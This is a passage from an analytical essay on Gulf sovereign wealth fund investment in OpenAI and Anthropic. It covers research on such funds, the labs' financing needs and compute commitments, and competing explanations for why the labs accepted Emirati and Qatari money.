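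In October 2018, soon after Khashoggi disappeared, Khosrowshahi withdrew from PIF's investment conference in Riyadh, which offended a large shareholder while the murder was in the headlines. A year later, speaking off the cuff, he defended that shareholder. The same Saudi official was on the board both times, so the official's presence alone doesn't explain why Khosrowshahi was so forgiving the second time. If the investment influenced him, it affected his spontaneous reactions more than his considered decisions.

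Self-censorship at a lab would be just as hard to prove. One sign would be a lab condemning a practice in countries that do not invest in it while ignoring the same practice in countries that do. Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 does not mention Abu Dhabi, which fits that pattern but has other plausible explanations. Companies rarely publish the drafts and messages that could show why a lab stayed silent, but lawsuits sometimes reveal them. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI made many of its founders' early emails public.

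### Research on sovereign wealth funds

Finance researchers have mostly asked how state investors affect a company's value, which is easier to measure than their political influence. *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) examined 227 purchases and 47 sales of shares in listed companies between 1987 and 2008. Share prices rose by about 1.5% relative to the market when a fund bought and fell by about 1.4% when one sold, so other investors generally welcomed the funds.

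The researchers also looked for later signs that the funds were active owners. In slightly more than half of the companies, they found at least one event that suggested monitoring or influence, such as a change in management, a deal with another business connected to the fund, or a helpful decision by the fund's home government. But a chief executive may leave after a fund invests for unrelated reasons, so this figure is better read as an upper limit. Kotter and Lel (2011), in *Friends or foes?*, found a similar rise in share prices but no substantial long-run effect on the companies' performance or governance, and concluded that the funds behaved much like passive investors.

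*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) made a more demanding comparison, between 1,018 state fund investments in listed companies from 1980 to 2012 and 5,975 investments by private financial institutions. Share prices rose in both groups, but by less when the buyer was a state fund. Profitability and sales growth also declined in the state funds' companies over the next three years. The discount was larger when a fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. This is some of the best evidence that political control of an investor can hurt a company, and it suggests that board seats deserve the most attention.

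*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) studied 2,662 investments by 29 funds and found that funds with politicians in their leadership were more likely to invest at home and tended to buy into industries whose prices were already high. MGX and QIA both have senior officials on their boards, so they may care more than a private fund about bringing projects to their own countries. If so, when they invest in a lab, they would most likely ask for a data centre or a local office.

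Other studies find that political considerations affect which countries and companies sovereign wealth funds invest in. Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012), in *Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment*, found that funds tended to invest in countries with which their own governments had weaker relations. Relations mattered more for where the funds invested than for how much. Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell (2017), in *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process*, found that the funds favored American companies that contributed to election campaigns. Such companies might give a foreign government useful political contacts in Washington. Neither study measured whether the funds changed the behavior of the companies they invested in.

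Only part of this research applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. The studies covered listed companies, many of them banks and industrial firms, where shareholders could usually elect the board. Shareholders cannot do this at the labs, so the damage that Bortolotti and colleagues associate with board seats is less likely there. But share prices would not reveal the influence that critics of the labs fear most. If Anthropic softened its policy papers to please Abu Dhabi and raised money more cheaply as a result, its share price might go up.

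Anthropic's listing will at least make some evidence easier to get. Large investment managers generally have to report their American-listed shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission within 45 days of the end of each quarter. If MGX files such a report, the size of its stake at the end of 2026 should become public by mid-February 2027. Researchers could then compare MGX's later purchases and sales with Anthropic's conduct, which they could not do while the company was private.

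### Whether backing rivals helps MGX

MGX's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI both help and limit it. It can decline any one funding round without missing the AI boom, so it has less reason to accept poor terms. It can also offer its money to whichever lab is most willing to build in Abu Dhabi. A lab that knows this may offer a concession before MGX asks.

A fund with shares in all the labs has more to lose from hurting any of them. If MGX punished OpenAI by refusing to support a funding round, and the valuation fell, MGX's existing shares would lose value too. MGX also cannot easily sell a large stake in an unlisted company in protest. Its threats are therefore more believable when they concern new money than when they would damage what it already owns.

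Holding stakes in rival labs also makes board seats and inside information harder to get. American antitrust law generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two large competing companies, and officials have applied the rule to investment firms even when they send a different representative to each board. In July 2024 Microsoft gave up its observer's seat at OpenAI while regulators were examining the partnership. Labs also have reason to be wary of a shareholder that meets their competitors, and OpenAI discouraged investors in its October 2024 round from backing rivals.

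Some economists worry that investors who own shares in several competitors will prefer them to compete less. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared ownership of American airlines raised ticket prices by 3% to 7%, though other researchers have disputed the result. Those shareholders were often among the largest in every airline. MGX's stakes are much smaller, and the labs' rapid releases and spending on chips give little sign that they have been competing less.

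MGX's record also counts against the idea that it invests in labs in exchange for data centres. It invested several times in OpenAI, which had agreed to a site in the Gulf, but it also bought Anthropic shares repeatedly although Anthropic had built nothing there. If Abu Dhabi had made local computing a condition of its money, MGX would presumably not have invested in Anthropic. It may have been satisfied with profits from both labs and a data centre from OpenAI alone.

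## Whether the labs needed the money, and other explanations

Amodei defended Gulf investment to his staff by saying that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. OpenAI made no such public claim about Abu Dhabi's money, though it could cite its losses to make the same defence. Labs can need money to different degrees. Money is indispensable if the lab would otherwise have to stop training frontier models, useful if the lab could carry on but with less compute, later, or on worse terms, and merely convenient if other investors would have supplied the same sum at about the same price. A lab has a strong excuse for taking indispensable money, but if the money was merely convenient, the lab enriched authoritarian rulers for very little in return.

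### OpenAI in autumn 2024

In September 2024 the New York Times reported, from documents OpenAI had shown to investors, that the company expected about $3.7 billion of revenue and a loss of roughly $5 billion that year, and hoped for $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025. OpenAI needed outside money, because no company can lose $5 billion a year for long on sales of that size.

OpenAI had other investors willing to provide the money. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told investors in late September that the $6.6 billion round was oversubscribed, meaning investors had offered more than OpenAI planned to take. Thrive, which led the round, reportedly negotiated the right to invest another $1 billion in 2025 at the same price if OpenAI met a revenue goal. OpenAI also announced a $4 billion credit line from a group of banks the day after it announced the round.

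MGX's contribution is undisclosed, but 5% of the round would have been $330 million, 10% $660 million and 20% $1.3 billion. Even $1.3 billion would have covered only about three months of OpenAI's losses, and the credit line was three times as big. A loan has to be repaid, so it is not a perfect substitute for selling shares. Still, on these figures MGX's money was convenient, or at most slightly useful.

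OpenAI has a better case if one looks beyond that round. Altman was already proposing data centres that would cost $100 billion each, which few investors could help finance. Three months after buying its first shares, MGX became one of the four initial equity funders of the American Stargate project. OpenAI may have wanted a relationship with a very rich state, which Thrive could not have offered, more than it wanted MGX's first investment. But this defence makes it harder to describe the sale as a small stake with no wider importance.

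### Anthropic in July 2025

Anthropic's prospectus contains much better figures for its financial position when Amodei wrote the memo. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, when it burned $1.5 billion of cash. In the first quarter, it spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue.

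The $3.5 billion that Anthropic raised in March would have lasted 14 months on its own at $250 million a month. Anthropic also arranged a $2.5 billion credit line with banks in May, so it was in no danger of running out of money that summer. According to Anthropic, its run-rate revenue, the current pace of sales projected over a year, grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion by August.

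Investors were interested but less certain than they later became. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) describes the venture firm Notable Capital's decision to join the March round at a $61.5 billion valuation. The bet looked eccentric at the time. Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks earlier. Notable had not invested at close to that valuation in 25 years.

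Amodei was worried about the cost of later models. *Build AI in America*, which Anthropic published in the same week as the memo, estimated that training one advanced model might take a two-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE was a $30 billion project, so five gigawatts at that price would cost $150 billion. Anthropic rents most of its capacity and would pay over many years. But *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the developer of a rented site borrows against the tenant's promise to pay. In July 2025 a lender had good reason to doubt such a promise from a company that had earned $1.2 billion in six months, and money in the bank would have made the promise more believable.

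Given what Amodei knew at the time, Gulf money was useful but not essential, and he did not call it essential. It could have been very useful if the Gulf funds had invested as much as he imagined.

In the first round after the memo, Anthropic raised $13 billion in September, having negotiated for up to $5 billion in July. QIA's contribution would have been $650 million if it supplied 5% of the round, or $2.6 billion if it supplied 20%, which is about a third of Anthropic's compute bill for 2025. Even in the 20% case, Anthropic would have raised at least $10.4 billion without QIA, more than twice its July target.

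### Anthropic's cash and commitments in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in its history and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Parekh. It had spent far more than the $9.4 billion difference, but customers' payments covered most of that spending. Mowshowitz's conclusion that Anthropic had "spent very little money" is therefore true only of investors' money. Most of the money it held was new, as $110.8 billion of financing had arrived in the first half of 2026.

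Anthropic also has spending commitments to set against this cash. Reported totals range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. Anthropic disclosed $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases at the end of June, largely of cloud computing. It also had $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started. After June it added about $245 billion through new or amended agreements, according to Global Data Center Hub. Together these come to $832 billion, close to the $800 billion that Parekh and Mowshowitz use, although Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap.

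The $417 billion figure is narrower. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe it as future leases of compute and infrastructure. It is larger than the lease total for June, so it probably includes leases that Anthropic signed later. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, dates the whole $417 billion to 31 December 2025. That date seems wrong, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases totaled only about $105 billion then. Forlini gets $567 billion by adding to the $417 billion as much as $150 billion of Google chip capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of commitments.

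The most complete figure is in a filing that Anthropic amended on 10 November, which listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations. Half will fall due after 2030, some as late as 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due within a year of the end of September at $70.7 billion. Some of the rest is conditional. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which had grown to at least $276.2 billion, fall due only as those companies deliver the capacity.

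If Anthropic's cash had not changed much since June, its IPO and the private sale alongside it left the company with about $250 billion. That would cover the next year's obligations three and a half times over, but it is less than 30% of its total obligations. Anthropic must get the rest from customers, and Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. So although Anthropic had plenty of cash in late 2026, it could still run short a few years later.

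### OpenAI in late 2026

OpenAI was in a weaker position by then. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. The Chinese financial site Jinrongjie's *OpenAI quarterly revenue surges nearly 50% to $10 billion* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, notes that an operating loss can differ from cash spent. Some costs, such as the falling value of equipment a company already owns, use no cash in that quarter.

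Investors also had a recent reason to be careful. In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

OpenAI's compute plans are harder to compare with its cash than Anthropic's, because OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a target of roughly $600 billion of total compute spending by 2030. The $1.4 trillion was a sum of long agreements, some of them conditional, while the $600 billion was a forecast of actual spending over a shorter time.

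OpenAI had put off its stock market listing until 2027, so it could not raise money from the public as Anthropic did that November. On 6 November OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of a new round, about as much as one quarter's operating loss, and it was still raising the rest days later. Emirati investors had reportedly committed far more than SoftBank or Coatue was considering. Gulf money comes closest to being indispensable in this case, at least for completing that round at that price.

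OpenAI could have lowered the price further. At a valuation 10% below $1.25 trillion, it would have sold 0.97% of the company for its $11 billion instead of 0.87%. The difference would have cost existing shareholders about $1.2 billion, or about 0.1% of the company. The bigger danger was that another cut would frighten the remaining investors, because OpenAI had already come down from the $1.4 trillion it hoped for. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, part of it conditional, so failing to close the November round would probably have slowed the company's spending without stopping its research.

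### If the Gulf funds had stayed out of Anthropic's $30 billion round

Anthropic's February 2026 round is the best one for estimating what refusing Gulf money would have cost. It raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, and QIA and MGX both took part. The table shows the effect of replacing their money if they had supplied 5%, 10% or 20% of the round. The price cuts are guesses about what would have attracted replacement investors, and they apply to every share in the round.

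| Gulf share | Gulf money | Increase needed from the other investors | Assumed price cut | Cost to existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.5 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.3 billion |
| 10% | $3 billion | 11% | 2% | $0.6 billion |
| 20% | $6 billion | 25% | 5% | $1.4 billion |

In the 20% case, the other investors put in $24 billion and would have had to put in $6 billion more, an increase of a quarter. Anthropic sold 7.89% of itself for $30 billion. At a 5% lower price, it would have had to sell 8.28% to raise the same amount. The extra 0.38% of a $380 billion company is worth about $1.4 billion. Existing shareholders would have lost that value by owning a slightly smaller share, but Anthropic would have had just as much cash for chips.

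The smaller shares are more realistic. MGX reportedly planned to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, or less than 3% of the round. QIA would have had to supply more than $5 billion for the two funds to reach 20%, but Anthropic did not name the fund among the leaders or co-leads.

Anthropic might not have needed a price cut. The round was $10 billion larger than Bloomberg had reported two days earlier, and that increase was more than the Gulf funds supplied even in the 20% case.

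If nobody had replaced the Gulf money, Anthropic would have had up to $6 billion less until May, when it raised $65 billion amid what Fortune (2026) described as "relentless demand". It could have waited comfortably, since it held more than twenty times that $6 billion at the end of June. Its share price more than doubled between the two rounds, so the shares it sold for $6 billion in February would have sold for about $14 billion in May. Refusing the Gulf funds could therefore have left Anthropic's other shareholders richer, though nobody in February could have counted on the price rising that much.

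Money from other sources could also have brought problems. By autumn 2026 Anthropic's suppliers were offering it large amounts of financing, including up to $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, according to Forlini. A lab that turned away a passive fund and relied more on a supplier would have avoided having a dictator as a shareholder, but it would have depended more on a company that can withhold chips from it.

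### The cost of having too little compute

The strongest evidence that more money would have helped Anthropic in 2025 is what it paid for compute a year later. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its long contracts. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), this was one of the two main reasons Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. Anthropic did not say how much more it paid, but if short-term capacity cost 25% more, it spent about $1 billion extra that quarter.

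Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. To have cheaper capacity in that quarter, it would have had to order between about March and September of 2025, the period when Amodei wrote the memo and QIA invested. So July 2025 was the right time for a lab to worry about being short of money.

It is less clear that money was the obstacle. Amodei said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025 that a lab that orders too little compute loses customers to its rivals, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay. According to EconoTimes, he said that Anthropic planned around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expected to beat nine times out of ten. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had underestimated its compute needs in the past. A few billion dollars more from the Gulf would have let it order somewhat more compute,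 because a company with more cash can survive a worse year. But caution about future sales probably limited its orders more than its cash balance did.

### Judging a 2025 decision by 2026 wealth

Amodei's July 2025 memo should be judged on the figures he had then, and on those figures he was right that the money would help. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and planning on such growth would have been reckless. In the first half of 2026, the company also raised more than five times what it had raised from its founding to the summer of 2025.

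This defence gets weaker with each later round. QIA first invested about six weeks after the memo, when Anthropic was still burning cash. When MGX co-led the round in February 2026, investors were offering so much that the round exceeded its reported target. By the IPO, Anthropic could easily have sold MGX's portion to someone else. Amodei had justified the policy by saying it was difficult to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic did not reconsider the policy when this became less difficult.

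### What each explanation would lead one to expect

Financial need explains why the labs wanted money, but not why they found Gulf money acceptable. Critics and defenders have offered four explanations for that.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were true |
|---|---|
| Capital pressure eroded the mission | The lab gives up more of its limits as it becomes shorter of money |
| The lab kept its policy view but would not bear the cost alone | It keeps asking for a common rule, and declines the money once it can do so without falling behind |
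| Its concerns were never meant to bar shareholders | It sells shares to Gulf funds in good times and bad, but holds its position on chips and data centres |
| It followed a change in American policy | The deals begin after the change, and the lab gives way to Washington on other matters too |

The accounts can overlap, and the same one need not fit both companies.

### Capital pressure

Biddle argues most clearly that Anthropic's mission gave way to money. He wrote in The Intercept that its stated aim of ensuring that democracies lead "comes with asterisks", though he also thought that the UAE's stake was probably small and its influence limited. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah whom Biddle interviewed, is harsher. He generally supports Anthropic's calls to restrict chip exports to China, but regards its arguments against authoritarianism as "a cynical policy position"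 that serves to keep regulation light. Tokson's view, unlike Biddle's, implies that Anthropic never sincerely held the principle, so the need for capital could not have eroded it.

Former employees have described the pressure in more general terms. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Twelve former OpenAI employees told a court in April 2025 that removing the nonprofit's control over the company would violate its mission. Sharma's letter and the employees' brief are evidence of commercial pressure at both labs, which few people doubt, but neither was about Gulf investors, and they provide little evidence of what the pressure caused.

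OpenAI's timeline does not fit this explanation well. Altman was seeking billions of dollars in the Middle East in 2023, before he published his article about democratic and authoritarian AI, and OpenAI is not known to have refused such money earlier. Anthropic's timeline fits better, since the company sought Gulf money for itself only when its rivals had far more capital. But if it had loosened its limits only because it was short of money, it should have become stricter in 2026, and it did not. The explanation can be modified to meet this objection. A company may lower a standard under pressure and then leave it there out of habit, because its new shareholders are behaving well and turning them away would be rude.

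Anthropic has also given up money over other principles, which a company with an eroded mission would be unlikely to do. In September 2025, days after announcing QIA's investment, it stopped selling Claude to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. If that means $300 million a year, it was about 6% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

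The dispute with the Pentagon could cost Anthropic more. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of lasting damage to its reputation and of customers delaying purchases or going elsewhere.

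These refusals are much better evidence of principle than turning down Saudi Arabia in the FTX sale, which cost Anthropic almost nothing. They show that Anthropic will lose money to control who uses its models and for what, but not that it would do so to keep a government from profiting. The Pentagon dispute also peaked in the month when Anthropic raised $30 billion, so it could afford to lose a customer more easily than in July 2025.

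### Refusing to bear the cost alone

Amodei gave this explanation when he wrote that Anthropic had tried and failed to stop the whole industry from moving closer to the Gulf. Benedict Evans similarly describes a race for capital. Such reasoning would also be in character for Anthropic. Mowshowitz found the same attitude in the company's prospectus, towards "Pacing the Frontier", a set of ideas for slowing or controlling frontier development. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if other labs don't, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

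This account is plausible for 2025. Anthropic had argued against moving large training clusters to the Gulf and kept arguing after it had lost. Its conduct in 2026 is harder to explain this way, because a reluctant participant in a race would be expected to slow down after taking the lead, or at least to ask the others to slow down with it. Anthropic was by then earning more than OpenAI and had plenty of willing investors, so it could have refused one more purchase by MGX without falling behind. It also did not use its stronger position to call for a rule against Gulf shareholders. Its May 2026 policy paper instead encouraged the export of American AI.

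A fair reply is that excluding existing shareholders from a later round would have reduced their percentage of the company slightly without taking away their profits. Once Anthropic had admitted QIA and MGX, refusing them further shares would have done very little for its original policy. If so, the decision of July 2025 was more important than Amodei's talk of going one round at a time suggests.

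### Whether the concerns ever covered shareholders

The third possibility is that Anthropic worried about who possesses powerful AI and cared much less about who profits from it. Amodei implied something close to this when he distinguished selling shares from handing over chips, although he also called the enrichment of dictators a real downside. This explanation fits the record well. Anthropic let a Mubadala subsidiary buy its shares in 2024, before it sought Gulf money for itself. It sold shares to Gulf funds both when money was scarce and when money was plentiful, and it has not announced a data centre in the region.

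Anthropic's rule about Chinese customers is also consistent with this explanation. Anthropic treats ownership as a way for a state to gain access to its models, but the rule covers only companies that are more than half Chinese-owned. A majority owner can use what the company buys, while a 1% stake in Anthropic does not by itself give the holder access to its models.

Anthropic may have given up less than it appears by refusing to build in the Gulf. It was short of compute in 2026, but the first phase of Stargate UAE was still not in service that December. Even if Anthropic had agreed to a site in Abu Dhabi in mid-2025, the site would probably not have relieved the shortage. Refusing will be a better test of Anthropic's position when the Gulf has gigawatts to rent and Anthropic is short of compute again.

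Two facts count against the explanation. Anthropic's executives reportedly cited national security when they ruled out Saudi money, so they thought that some shareholders mattered. And Biddle found internet records showing that G42 and MGX had both set up their systems to give staff access to Anthropic's tools. The records don't show how staff used the tools, though at MGX they probably wrote investment memos. Still, if Anthropic's real concern were authoritarian governments using its models, it would presumably be warier of a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser as a customer than as a shareholder. Its policy makes more sense as one about China, with exceptions for countries friendly to the US.

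The same explanation is simpler for OpenAI. Altman's article was about which countries should lead, and he was discussing chip plants and data centres with the UAE both before and after he wrote it. He evidently counted the Emiratis as partners. That is consistent with the article only if his democratic coalition could include a monarchy that bans political parties, and he did not tell his readers that it could.

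### Following Washington

Some of the labs' actions look like responses to the American government. Biddle wrote that Anthropic "is aware of which way the wind blows from Washington to Silicon Valley". OpenAI said it had developed Stargate UAE in close coordination with the government. It announced the project nine days after the Trump administration said it would drop the Biden limits on chip exports. Without that change, OpenAI and G42 could hardly have planned a gigawatt cluster within a five-gigawatt campus.

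The share sales began too early for this to explain them. Mubadala's subsidiary agreed to buy Anthropic shares in March 2024, and MGX invested in OpenAI that October, both under President Biden. His officials had already been encouraging American companies to work with the UAE on some terms, which may have made the Emiratis seem respectable before Trump returned to office. But no obvious policy change in 2024 prompted either purchase.

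Anthropic's decision in July 2025 came two months after the new administration had embraced the Gulf. In the memo Amodei presented that as a defeat. The company also continued to oppose chip sales to China that the administration allowed, and it fought the Pentagon in court, so it was not simply following Washington. The change in policy seems to have affected Anthropic indirectly, by letting its competitors go further and by making a Gulf shareholder less likely to cause trouble with the government. OpenAI could not have built its data centre in the UAE without the change, though Altman had wanted to build there well before Washington would let him.
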